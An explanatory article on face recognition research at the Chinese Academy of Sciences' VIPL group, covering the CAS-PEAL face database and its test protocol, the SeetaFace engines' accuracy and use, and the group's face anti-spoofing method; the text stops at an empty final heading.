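# Face recognition research at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences: CAS-PEAL, SeetaFace and SeetaTech

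## The research group and its controlled face database, CAS-PEAL

The Visual Information Processing and Learning group (VIPL) does computer-vision research at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) in Beijing, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its face researchers write software that finds faces in images, identifies them, and detects attempts to fool a camera with a photograph or a mask. The group built CAS-PEAL, a database of nearly 100,000 studio photographs of Chinese faces, and released SeetaFace, an open-source face recognition engine. The group's technology has reached Chinese public-security authorities, which connects its research to the dispute over surveillance in China.

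VIPL began its face recognition work in 1999 and has since accumulated more than 300 papers and 25,000 citations, according to the group's own web page, *Face Recognition*. Some of this work won a second-class National Science and Technology Progress Award in 2005 and a second-class State Natural Science Award in 2015. The company SeetaTech followed in 2016.

Three of the senior researchers in the early years had studied or worked at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Gao Wen (Gao is the family name) taught there until 1995, worked at ICT from 1996 to 2005, where he was director for part of that time, and then moved to Peking University. Chen Xilin was a professor in Harbin and a visiting scholar at Carnegie Mellon University before he joined ICT in 2004. Shan Shiguang earned his master's degree in Harbin and, in 2004, his doctorate at ICT, and became vice director of a joint laboratory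 that ICT ran with the company ISVISION. In 2008 Chen and Shan also belonged to the academy's Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing. Shan now leads the face group with Kan Meina and Zhang Jie.

### How face recognition works

*2D Face Recognition* (Günther, El Shafey and Marcel, 2017), a survey of the field, describes the steps that most systems share. The software first detects the face, estimating its position and size in the image. It then aligns the face by rotating and scaling the image until the eyes are at fixed positions, crops the image to the face, and often corrects the brightness. From the aligned crop it computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. The crudest feature vector is the grey value of every pixel, so a crop of 64 by 64 pixels gives 4,096 numbers. Better feature vectors keep the differences between people and suppress the differences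 between photographs of the same person.

The last step compares two feature vectors. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and decreases as the angle grows.

How the system uses the score depends on the task. In verification, it checks whether two images show the same person, as when a gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph, and accepts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. In identification, it searches a gallery of images of known people for the person in another image, called the probe. Researchers usually report the rank-1 identification rate, the share of probes for which the system ranks the right person first.

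A verification system can wrongly reject a genuine pair or accept two different people as one. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but also makes the system reject more genuine pairs, so an accuracy figure for verification means little unless the false accept rate is reported with it.

### Building the database

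Several public face databases existed by the early 2000s, but each lacked either scale or systematic variation. The American FERET collection held 14,051 images of more than 1,000 people, but its variation was fairly simple and unsystematic. Carnegie Mellon's PIE database varied pose and lighting with great care but covered only 68 people, and the Yale Face Database B covered ten. *The CAS-PEAL Large-Scale Chinese Face Database and Baseline Evaluations* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to get both scale and control. PEAL stands for pose, expression, accessories and lighting. According to *Face Databases* (Gross, 2005), a review of 27 such collections, the group took the photographs between August 2002 and April 2003 with funding from a national high-technology programme.

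The studio measured four by five metres. Nine cheap digital cameras, each with a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, were mounted on a horizontal semicircular arm with a radius of 0.8 metres. They all pointed at the centre, where the subject sat on a height-adjustable chair facing the middle camera. The cameras were 22.5 degrees apart for the first 101 subjects and 15 degrees apart for the rest. Each subject looked straight ahead, then up by about 30 degrees, then down by about 30 degrees, which gave 27 images in total. Gao and colleagues describe each set of nine as a single shot, while Gross says the cameras fired one after another within two seconds.

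To vary the lighting, the group placed fifteen fluorescent lamps around the chair, at five horizontal angles and three heights, and switched them on in turn. Meanwhile, two covered lamps, pointed at the ceiling, imitated ordinary room light. The Carnegie Mellon and Yale databases had used flashes, which allow stricter control, but Gao and colleagues gave up some of that control for lighting that looked more like a real room's.

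Subjects also smiled, frowned, looked surprised, closed their eyes and opened their mouths. Those who were willing wore three hats and three pairs of glasses in turn. The hats were also meant to vary how much hair was visible, because a person's hair is the same in every picture from one sitting and an algorithm may learn the hairstyle instead of the face. Coloured blankets behind the chair varied the background, which can change how the face comes out because consumer cameras adjust exposure and colour to the whole scene. Some people also sat at different distances from the camera. The paper gives these as 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, while Gross lists 1.2 and 1.4. After half a year, 66 people came back for a second session.

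The full database holds 99,594 images of 1,040 people, 595 men and 445 women. *CAS-PEAL*, an earlier account by the same group (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2005), gives the total as 99,450 images. Few subjects completed the whole programme, but each was photographed with at least two kinds of variation.

### The released subset

Other researchers receive only a part of this, called CAS-PEAL-R1, with 30,863 images of the same 1,040 people. In its frontal component, everyone looks straight into the middle camera. For this component, 377 people were photographed with different expressions, 438 with accessories, 233 under at least nine lighting conditions, 297 against different backgrounds, 296 at different distances, and the 66 returning subjects in two sessions. The non-frontal component shows all 1,040 people in 21 of the 27 poses, with nothing else varied. The group converted the pictures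 to greyscale and cropped them to 360 by 480 pixels. Each file name encodes the conditions of the photograph and the subject's sex and age group, and a separate list gives the position of the eyes.

One field in the file name concerns privacy. Only images with a particular label in that field and a subject number below 100 may appear in print, and only in publications on face recognition research. At most 99 of the 1,040 people can therefore appear as example faces in a paper. The rule does not limit how many research groups can hold the files. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the group released data for research only and decided on requests case by case. By the time of the 2008 paper, more than 150 research groups had a copy.

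Access to CAS-PEAL today depends on the original distributor. Bob's *User's Guide*, the manual for an open-source package that runs tests on CAS-PEAL-R1, provides file lists and code but directs users to the CAS-PEAL site for the images. VIPL has kept case-by-case access for a later collection of face videos, made for research on measuring heart rate by camera. Users must sign an agreement and may be liable for civil damages if they breach it.

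People tend to recognise faces of their own ethnic group better than others. This is called the cross-race effect, and an algorithm developed on one group's faces may show something similar. Most databases of the time consisted mainly of Caucasian faces. Gao and colleagues also hoped that their database of Chinese faces would make it possible to study the effect in algorithms. They call their subjects "Mongolian", a dated racial term for East Asians generally that doesn't refer to the country of Mongolia.

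The 2008 paper does not carry out such a study, since it used only Chinese faces. Comparing one algorithm's scores on CAS-PEAL and on an American database would not be enough either, because the two sets differ in cameras, lighting and poses as well as in the people, and any of these differences could produce a gap in the scores. A clean test needs faces from several groups photographed under the same conditions, and CAS-PEAL supplies one of those groups.

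### The test protocol

The group published a protocol with fixed image lists so that everyone would test on the same pictures. Algorithms may learn from a training set of 1,200 images, with four frontal pictures of each of 300 randomly chosen people. The gallery has one normal image of each of the 1,040 people. Nine probe sets each isolate one main variation. Six contain frontal images and cover expression, accessories, lighting, background, distance and time. The other three cover the head positions (up, level and down) as seen from the different cameras.

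Three two-way choices then define eight test methods:

- The algorithm learns only from the prescribed training set, or from any images outside the test.
- It finds the face and the eyes by itself, or receives the eye positions in advance.
- It performs identification or verification.

Whether the eye positions are supplied matters because many algorithms of the period lost accuracy abruptly when those positions were slightly off, and no automatic eye finder is perfect. Gao and colleagues ran their baselines on identification, using the prescribed training set and supplied eye positions, so their results leave out the errors that a working system makes before it starts to compare faces.

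For verification, the protocol compares every probe with all 1,040 gallery images, of which one shows the right person and the rest show strangers. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the system wrongly accepts about one stranger per probe. With 10 million people enrolled, the same rate would produce about 10,000 false matches per probe, so a system can do very well on this database and still return an unmanageable number of false matches when it searches a national register. Reducing that to one per probe would require a false accept rate of about one in 10 million, which CAS-PEAL-R1 is too small to measure with any precision. Even if all 30,863 released images served as probes, they would give some 32 million comparisons with strangers, and the expected number of errors at that rate would be about three.

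Günther and colleagues raise a different objection: the protocol is biased, meaning that the same people can appear in both training and testing. The 300 people in the training set make up 29% of the gallery. Gao and colleagues removed the training images from the probe sets, but other pictures of those 300 people remain. Günther and colleagues argue that this favours algorithms that use people's identities during training, because they can learn what distinguishes these particular individuals, an advantage that deployed systems rarely have.

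### What the tests found

Gao and colleagues tried four algorithms, which they chose as a reference for later work.

Principal component analysis (PCA), also known as eigenfaces, finds the directions along which the training images vary most and describes each face by its position along them. It ignores who is in each image, so a strong shadow may affect the description more than the shape of a nose. The second algorithm adds linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the identities to find the directions that maximize the ratio of the scatter between different people to the scatter among images of the same person.

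The third algorithm applies the same two steps to Gabor features instead of grey values. A Gabor filter is a small wave pattern that fades towards its edges and responds to stripes and contours of one width and direction. The group used 40 filters, in five sizes and eight directions, and sampled their output on a 15-by-15 grid, which gives 9,000 numbers per face. These features tolerate moderate changes in lighting and small shifts of the image.

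The fourth, local Gabor binary pattern histogram sequence (LGBPHS), was the group's own. It also starts from Gabor filters, but then records whether each point's neighbours are brighter or darker, counts the resulting patterns in each region, and compares the counts. It needs no training, so it doesn't benefit from the overlap of people that Günther and colleagues criticise.

Among the frontal sets, the one with varied lighting was the hardest, followed by the one with accessories. Glasses hide parts of the face and cause reflections, and the brim of a cap casts a shadow over it. Gabor features raised the mean identification rate of the PCA and LDA method by 14.6 points on frontal images and 9.6 points on non-frontal ones. (The paper gives these gains as percentages, most naturally read as percentage points.) The best method of correcting brightness beforehand depended on the algorithm and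 the probe set. Of the three head positions, looking down gave the worst results, since a lowered head hides or distorts more of the face. LGBPHS did far better there than the other algorithms, but even its rates on non-frontal images were very low.

The paper shows its rates for each probe set only in charts, but later tests by others give figures for the same sets. *Multi-Directional Multi-Level Dual-Cross Patterns for Robust Face Recognition* (2014) compares a new feature, dual-cross patterns (DCP), with older ones, including local binary patterns, which record whether neighbouring pixels are brighter or darker without using Gabor filters, and local Gabor XOR patterns (LGXP), which do use them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Selection via Sparse Approximation for Face Recognition*, tested their own version of Gabor features with PCA and LDA on five of the frontal sets.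 The table gives rank-1 identification rates in per cent.

| Probe set | Local binary patterns | LGXP | DCP | Gabor with PCA and LDA, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 94.27 | 94.97 | 96.11 | 92.68 |
| Accessories | 91.82 | 91.33 | 92.82 | 84.55 |
| Lighting | 46.90 | 63.26 | 50.25 | – |
| Time | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.97 |
| Background | 99.46 | 99.28 | 99.10 | 98.19 |
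| Distance | 99.64 | 99.64 | 99.64 | 98.91 |
| Looking up | 60.32 | 39.46 | 65.39 | – |
| Head level, seen from different angles | 83.66 | 66.83 | 87.44 | – |
| Looking down | 44.60 | 22.91 | 51.30 | – |

The order of difficulty matches the group's own: lighting is by far the hardest frontal set, followed by accessories, and looking down is the hardest pose. According to the 2014 paper, the lighting pictures are also badly blurred, so the lighting may not account for all of the difficulty. The first three columns somewhat overstate performance because the researchers tuned each feature's settings for the best average over these same nine sets.

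The table also shows that Gabor filters do not always help. LGXP beats plain local binary patterns by 16 points on lighting but loses to them by about 22 points when the subject looks down. Gao and colleagues found a gain on non-frontal faces when they combined Gabor features with PCA and LDA, but not every method built on Gabor filters shares it. Training on identities also makes a large difference. When Liang and colleagues matched Gabor features to the nearest gallery image without PCA and LDA, the rate on accessories was 63.63%, about 21 points lower. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the 300 people who appear in both the training and test sets.

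A gap of six months between pictures reduced accuracy only a little at ICT. This looks surprising because pictures taken on different days had been much harder to match in the American FERET tests. But the light and pose had also changed in those tests, while ICT's subjects returned to the same room, lamps and cameras. The ICT set is also tiny, with one picture for each of the 66 returning subjects, so the 96.97% in the last column means two mistakes. Six months is also a short time for a face to age. Gao and colleagues cite an American vendor test of 2002 in which identification rates fell by about five points per year.

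Because a studio database changes one condition while keeping the rest fixed, the cause of a drop in the score is easy to identify. This let the group separate the effects of ageing and lighting, which FERET could not do. The same design makes the scores a poor predictor of performance on surveillance images, where a face can be lowered, lit from one side and blurred all at once. No CAS-PEAL-R1 probe set combines its variations in this way. Every probe also shows someone who is in the gallery, whereas most people who walk past a camera are not on any list. Gao and colleagues mention this more general task, known as a watch list, but none of their eight test methods covers it.

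Results on the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, an American test set, suggest how much studio conditions help recognition. The test set uses the same kind of controlled reference photographs throughout and varies only the pictures matched against them. *Multi-Directional Multi-Level Dual-Cross Patterns for Robust Face Recognition* reports that, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, local binary patterns accepted 87.43% of genuine pairs with controlled pictures but 19.27% with uncontrolled ones, many of which were blurred and unevenly lit. DCP, the paper's own feature, fell from 91.12% to 22.62%. Both features were designed by hand before deep neural networks became dominant in the field, and these rates do not describe current systems.

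## The SeetaFace engine and its results on web photographs

In September 2016 VIPL released SeetaFace, a face recognition engine built on a deep neural network, which learns its features from example images. Anyone could download the code and the trained models. VIPL's documentation describes three modules, which detect faces, locate landmarks on them, and compute feature vectors. All three are written in C++ and run on an ordinary processor. The group reported the engine's accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, in which pose, lighting and expression vary freely.

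### Finding the face and its landmarks

A face can appear anywhere in an image and at any size, so the detector slides a window across the image at many scales and tests each position. A 640 by 480 pixel image contains over a million windows if faces may be as small as 20 by 20 pixels, according to *Funnel-structured cascade for multi-view face detection with alignment-awareness* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2017). Nearly all of these windows show no face, so the detector's speed depends on how little computation it needs to discard them.

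The SeetaFace detector works in three stages. The first has a separate classifier for each range of viewing angles, because a profile looks very different from a frontal face. These classifiers rely on simple brightness patterns, each of which takes a single memory lookup. An image window goes on to the second stage if any classifier accepts it. This keeps most of the real faces but also lets through every classifier's false detections.

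The second stage passes the surviving windows through three small neural networks in turn, each with 15 or 20 hidden units. The third stage uses two larger networks that handle all viewing angles together. Because the middle of the window covers the nose in a frontal face but the cheek in a profile, this stage computes its features around the estimated positions of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the centre of the mouth. Its first network decides whether the window contains a face and also improves the position estimates, which the second network then uses.

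The alignment module locates five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It consists of several auto-encoders in a row. These are networks that first learn to compress and reconstruct their input, and here they are then trained to predict landmark positions. The first network makes a rough estimate from the whole face, and the later ones refine it using the detail around each point. VIPL reports a speed of more than 200 frames per second on a desktop processor. The engine then uses the five points to bring the face into a standard position in an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

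### VIPLFaceNet

The third module is a convolutional neural network. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. Fully connected layers at the end combine the channels into a single list of numbers.

In *VIPLFaceNet*, Liu, Kan and colleagues (2016) modified AlexNet, a 2012 object recognition network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 to 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the second layer, which had 5-by-5 filters, with two layers of 3-by-3 filters. If the number of channels stays the same, these two layers cover the same 5-by-5 area with 18 weights for each connection between channels instead of 25. The group added one more convolutional layer, for a total of seven. They also removed AlexNet's normalization layers and halved the second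 fully connected layer to 2,048 outputs.

This version still needed almost 90% of AlexNet's computation, so the group cut the number of channels. The seven layers of the final network have 48, 128, 128, 256, 192, 192 and 128 channels, while AlexNet's five have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256. The smaller network needs about 60% of AlexNet's computation.

During training, the last layer has one output for each person in the training set, and the network learns to identify the person in each picture. The finished engine instead uses the 2,048 outputs of the second-to-last layer as the feature vector, which also works for people who were not in the training set. It compares two faces by computing the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

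### The fast normalization layer

As a network trains, its weights change, and so does the scale of the values that each layer passes to the next. This slows learning. The fast normalization layer keeps the scale constant. For each output of a layer, it takes the values x₁, …, x_N that the N images of a training batch produce and computes their mean μ and variance v:

μ = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N

v = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_N − μ)²) / N

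It then replaces each value xᵢ with (xᵢ − μ) / √v, so that the batch has a mean of zero and variance of one. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, in which each new batch has a weight of 1%. The finished engine uses these averages because it may have only one face to process.

Batch normalization, published in 2015, does the same but then lets the network learn a new scale and offset for each output. Liu and colleagues left out this step to save memory and computation. They tested their networks with and without the new layer but did not compare it with ordinary batch normalization, so it is unclear whether leaving out the step affects accuracy.

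The layer allowed a learning rate four times as high and cut training from 80 passes through the data to 15. Training time on the same type of graphics card fell from 40 hours to 8, while the time to process one face rose from 145 to 150 milliseconds. VIPLFaceNet with the layer took 12% as long to train as AlexNet without it, which took 67 hours. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 20%, which is actually the ratio of VIPLFaceNet's training times with and without the layer.

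### Results on LFW

LFW's standard verification test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person twice and half showing two different people. Liu and colleagues trained on 479,777 images of 10,575 people from CASIA-Web, a public collection of web photographs. VIPLFaceNet judged 98.60% of the LFW pairs correctly, or about 84 errors. AlexNet with the same normalization layer and training data reached 97.70%, or about 138 errors. Google's FaceNet had already scored 99.63%, but Google trained it on 200 million images.

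The group also ran closed-set and open-set identification tests on LFW. In the closed-set test, every probe shows someone in the gallery, and the score is the rank-1 identification rate. In the open-set test, some probes show strangers, who are not in the gallery. The system must identify enrolled people correctly and report no match for strangers. The false alarm rate is the share of strangers for whom it reports a match. The table gives all results as percentages, and every network includes the fast normalization layer.

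| Network | Verification accuracy | Closed-set identification | Open-set identification at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.70 | 89.26 | 58.72 |
| VIPLFaceNet before the cut in channels | 98.62 | 92.79 | 68.13 |
| VIPLFaceNet | 98.60 | 91.95 | 63.26 |

The network that got 98.60% of pairs right missed or misnamed more than a third of the enrolled people in the open-set test. Most of the difference comes from the number of comparisons. In verification, the system makes one comparison per decision, and testers can set the threshold to balance the two kinds of error. If half of the 84 verification errors were false matches, the false accept rate would be 1.4%. In open-set identification, the system compares a stranger with everyone in the gallery, and a single score above the threshold causes a false alarm.

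Liu and colleagues do not say how many people were in the gallery. If there were 1,000, keeping false alarms at 1% would require a false accept rate of about 0.01 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, for each comparison. That is about 1,400 times stricter than 1.4%. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.) The threshold must therefore be much higher, so many genuine matches fall below it, especially those with a large difference in pose or lighting between the two photographs. The right person must also have the highest score in the gallery. The closed-set result suggests that this requirement causes less of the loss than the threshold does, since the network ranked the right person first for 91.95% of probes without a threshold.

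The open-set test resembles the watch-list task that the CAS-PEAL protocol left out, and its result is more informative for surveillance than the verification figure. It also shows a clearer difference between the networks, since cutting the channels lowered verification accuracy by about one pair in 6,000 but open-set identification by almost five percentage points.

LFW's verification test is also too small to measure low false accept rates. It has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to three errors, and a rate of one in 100,000 can't be measured at all. Small differences in overall accuracy also mean little. The group tried five ways of cropping the face on the test pairs themselves and got accuracies from 98.12% to 98.60%. The published figure is the highest of these. The second-best crop, at 98.57%, made about two more errors.

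### The accuracy of the released model

The downloadable SeetaFace engine has a lower score than the model in the paper. The documentation of its identification module gives an accuracy of 97.1% on LFW, or about 174 errors, twice as many as in the paper. The module uses a different model with the same basic design, which VIPL trained on 1.4 million images of 16,000 people, about three times as many images as in the paper. The documentation says that these people include East Asians and Caucasians, but gives neither the proportions nor separate accuracy figures, so the model's results provide no evidence about the cross-race effect.

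The test also used a different face detector. To reproduce the 97.1%, users must run SeetaFace's own detector and alignment module, and use the central region of the photograph where the detector misses a face. The paper used an earlier VIPL detector. A badly placed crop can cause an error even if the recognition network is good, so some of the extra errors may come from detection or alignment.

The documentation also names a different LFW protocol, image-restricted, which in its strict form lets developers train only on image pairs labeled as the same person or different people, without using names. The paper followed the unrestricted protocol with outside training data. The change of protocol probably explains little of the gap, because both protocols use the same test pairs and the released model was also trained on outside images sorted by person.

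Input size may also have contributed to the gap. The released network takes the whole image of 256 by 256 pixels, while the paper's best result came from crops of 227 by 227. In the paper's comparison, the larger size lowered accuracy to 98.12%. VIPL did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. For users of the engine, 97.1% is the relevant figure.

### SeetaFace2 and SeetaFace6

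The first engine came with a two-clause BSD licence, which allows commercial use. SeetaFace2 followed in August 2019 with similar terms. Its licence lists SeetaTech (2019), the company that the group founded, and ICT as copyright holders. Anyone redistributing the software must keep the copyright notice and the disclaimer but need not say how they use it. Any company or police force could therefore build on SeetaFace without asking permission, whereas VIPL had released the CAS-PEAL photographs for research only and decided on each request.

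SeetaFace6 came out in 2020. SeetaTech's documentation, *SeetaFace6*, says that the free and commercial editions had previously been out of step and that this release matched the commercial one. It is free for commercial and personal use. Besides recognition, it estimates age and sex, judges image quality, detects masks and checks whether a face is live. The company offered three recognition models:

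| Model | Network | Time on a desktop processor (i7-6700) | Time on a chip for small devices (RK3399) | Numbers in the feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | ResNet-50 | 57 ms | 300 ms | 1,024 |
| Masked faces | ResNet-50 | 34 ms | 150 ms | 512 |
| General, small | Mobile FaceNet | 9 ms | 70 ms | 512 |

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers, which makes such a deep network easier to train. Mobile FaceNet is a much smaller network for phones and similar devices. According to SeetaTech, new software for running the networks raised the speed of ResNet-50 on an i7 processor from 8 faces per second in SeetaFace2 to 20, although the reported time of 57 milliseconds per face equals only 17 to 18 faces per second.

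The model for masked faces was a response to the pandemic. A mask covers the mouth and usually the nose, which together contain three of the five landmarks that the engine uses for alignment. SeetaFace6 therefore has separate landmark and recognition models for masked faces. The documentation's overview gives speeds but no accuracy figures for either masked or unmasked faces.

SeetaTech says the training set for SeetaFace6 has over 100 million images, at least 70 times as many as the set for the 2016 model. It does not say in the documentation where the images came from, how many people they show or whether those people agreed. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) described in *WebFace260M* how they gathered a set of similar size. They compiled a list of 4 million names, downloaded 260 million faces from the internet and cleaned the result to 42 million faces of 2 million people. SeetaTech could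 have collected its images from the web in the same way or used other sources, such as images from customers.

### Use and maintenance

Many developers took up the engine. The original repository had 4,602 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and 1,775 copies in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Kandi, another index, lists 2,015 stars and 603 copies for the second version, SeetaFace2. These counts measure interest among programmers, and many of the copies may never have run in a product.

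Projects that include the code are better evidence. Docs.rs' *rustface 0.1.7* documents a translation of the 2016 detector into the programming language Rust. Apache Teaclave, a platform for computing on confidential data, includes this translation in its code. The model file in rustface's example has "frontal" in its name, so the public detector may cover a narrower range of angles than the one in the paper. Deepin, a Chinese version of Linux, has a face recognition service that its developers describe as "powered by Seetaface", according to Ecosyste.ms. Deepin introduced face unlock in version 20.5, according to It's FOSS's *Deepin OS Becomes the First Linux Distro to Offer Face Unlock*.

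ViewFaceCore, an independent package, lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use SeetaFace6. *ViewFaceCore*, the package's listing on the .NET software registry NuGet, includes one count of 70,204 downloads, up from 39,492 in an earlier copy. The model for masked faces had 71,431 downloads, about twice as many as the general model. Download counts do not measure the number of users, since automated systems may download the same package each time they rebuild a program. They also do not show who uses the engine or for what.

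Outside developers have done the recent maintenance on these projects. When Ecosyste.ms checked the original repository in October 2024, it had received no new code since April 2020. ViewFaceCore's code last changed in September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. A successor, listed on NuGet as *SeetaFace6Sharp 1.0.10*, had five releases between 29 January and 1 February 2025, but its eleven versions together have about 5,400 downloads. Deepin's developers last changed their service in October 2025. These changes keep the software working on newer systems but do not imply that anyone has retrained the recognition models.

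### How the engine compares with newer systems

LFW no longer separates good systems from one another. *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, by Wang and Feng, describes a free recognition model for OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library. The model takes up only 36.9 megabytes and scores 99.60% on LFW, making about 24 errors, compared with 174 for the SeetaFace model of 2016. On CPLFW, which pairs photographs of faces in different poses, its accuracy drops to 91.05%, an error rate more than 20 times as high. A system can therefore be nearly perfect on LFW and still have trouble with turned heads.

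Even these figures may be optimistic for a working system, because Wang and Feng list a different threshold for each benchmark. A match requires a cosine similarity of 0.363 on LFW but 0.275 on CPLFW. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of image a camera will capture next. With the LFW threshold, the system would reject more pairs of pictures showing the same person in different poses, and with the CPLFW threshold it would accept more strangers in easy frontal pictures.

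Independent tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) come closer to the scale of a national register. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports identification tests on 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, and on smaller sets of side views, webcam images, and pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. By the same calculation as before, a false alarm rate of 1% with 12.3 million people in the gallery requires a false accept rate of roughly one in 1.2 billion, and results on LFW cannot show whether an algorithm achieves that.

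Companies and universities both enter NIST's tests. An undated article, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition*, counts more than 300 developers and 1,014 algorithms. NIST (2020) lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University among the returning developers in its one-to-one test and XForward AI, a company whose researchers later worked on WebFace260M, among the new ones. *WebFace260M* reports that a model trained on the dataset's cleaned images ranked third among 430 entries. It is unclear whether ICT or SeetaTech ever entered. Without a NIST result or published accuracy figures for SeetaFace6, the 2016 figure of 97.1% is weak evidence of how well SeetaTech's later commercial systems recognise faces.

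## Telling live faces from photographs, screens and masks

A face matcher compares two faces but does not check whether either belongs to a living person in front of the camera. Because a good matcher gives similar feature vectors to all pictures of one person, it should also accept a sharp photograph held up to the lens. An unattended system therefore needs a separate check, called face anti-spoofing or liveness detection, to distinguish a live face from a presentation attack.

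Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST's test of such software, distinguish two motives for an attack. The attacker may want to pass for someone else (impersonation), for example to get into a bank account, or to avoid recognition (evasion), for example when entering a casino. The most common attacks use printed photographs, or pictures and videos replayed on a screen. Others use paper, rigid or silicone masks, wax figures or make-up.

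A detector can err by accepting an attack or by rejecting a live face. The usual measure, the half total error rate (HTER), is the average of the two error rates, and guessing gives 50%. An HTER of 10% can mean that a fifth of attacks get through and no live user is turned away, or the reverse. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random live face gets a higher liveness score than a random attack.

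### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar datasets

Prints and screens leave traces in an image, such as distorted colours or the ripple patterns of a display. But every dataset also has its own cameras, screens, rooms and lighting. A network trained to separate live from fake faces in one dataset may rely on these accidental features and then fail when the equipment changes. Researchers call data recorded under one set of conditions a domain, and usually treat each dataset as a separate domain.

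In the standard test of this problem, a detector is trained on three of four public datasets (MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Idiap Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU) and tested on the fourth. *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists results for older detectors. One that used local binary patterns had a half total error rate (HTER) of 50% or more on three of the four datasets, no better than guessing. An ordinary convolutional network had an HTER of 29% to 35%.

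### Single-side domain generalization

Earlier attempts at domain generalization tried to make the features of different datasets indistinguishable, for both live and fake faces. Jia, Zhang, Shan and Chen, all at ICT, argued that this is too difficult for fake faces, which differ in the kind of attack and in how people recorded them. Live faces should differ little between datasets, because they all come from pointing a camera at a real person. The group's method, single-side domain generalization (SSDG), therefore draws the features of live faces from all datasets together but keeps those of fake faces separated by dataset.

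It does this partly through adversarial training, in which two networks have opposite goals. The feature generator G turns a face into a feature vector. The discriminator D receives the feature vectors of live faces only and estimates which dataset each one came from. Its loss is

L_adv = −average of log D_y(G(x))

where x is a live face, y is its dataset and D_y is the probability that the discriminator gives to that dataset. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and the generator to raise it. If the live faces of three datasets become indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than give each dataset a probability of one third, and the loss is log 3, or about 1.1.

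Both networks train at the same time. A layer between them reverses the sign of the discriminator's training signal before it reaches the generator and multiplies it by 2 / (1 + e^(−10k)) − 1, where k is the fraction of training completed. This factor rises from 0 to almost 1, so the noisy signal from an untrained discriminator has little effect on the generator early on.

The second part is the asymmetric triplet loss. With three training datasets, it sorts the faces into four categories: one for all live faces and one for the fakes of each dataset. Each triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive example p from the same category and a negative example n from another. The loss adds up, over all triplets,

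‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α

where f gives the feature vector and α is a margin, set to 0.1. Lowering the loss moves the anchor towards the positive example and away from the negative one. The formula itself is the usual triplet loss, and the asymmetry lies in the categories. Two live faces from different datasets count as the same category and move together, while two fakes from different datasets move apart.

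A classifier also learns to separate live from fake faces, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts. The method scales all feature vectors to the same length because their length otherwise varies with image quality. It scales the classifier's weights in the same way.

The table gives the HTER in per cent on the dataset left out of training. MADDG, from 2019, was the best earlier method. The symmetric baseline applies adversarial training to fakes as well as live faces and uses only two categories in the triplet loss. The last three rows show results for SSDG with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with one component removed in each.

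| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Idiap | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG | 17.69 | 24.50 | 22.19 | 27.89 | 23.1 |
| SSDG with MADDG's network | 16.67 | 23.11 | 18.21 | 25.17 | 20.8 |
| Symmetric baseline, ResNet-18 | 9.52 | 12.78 | 12.86 | 16.46 | 12.9 |
| SSDG, ResNet-18 | 7.38 | 10.44 | 11.71 | 15.61 | 11.3 |
| – without triplet loss | 8.81 | 14.33 | 15.21 | 21.98 | 15.1 |
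| – without adversarial training | 11.19 | 12.89 | 12.14 | 18.06 | 13.6 |
| – without normalization | 10.24 | 12.78 | 12.64 | 15.99 | 12.9 |

SSDG halves MADDG's mean error, but most of the improvement comes from switching to ResNet-18. With MADDG's own network, SSDG lowers the error by only 2.3 points, and ResNet-18 lowers it by another 9.5. The symmetric baseline with ResNet-18 has a mean error of 12.9%, and treating live and fake faces differently lowers that by about 1.6 points. Normalization, which is unrelated to this asymmetry, lowers the error by about as much. Still, SSDG beats the symmetric baseline on all four datasets with both networks, so the asymmetry does seem to help.

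Jia and colleagues do not say how they chose the threshold for the HTER. If they set it on the test dataset, the reported error rates are lower than a new installation would get. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, and for SSDG with ResNet-18 it ranges from 91.54% on OULU-NPU to 97.17% on MSU-MFSD.

### Newer detectors from the group

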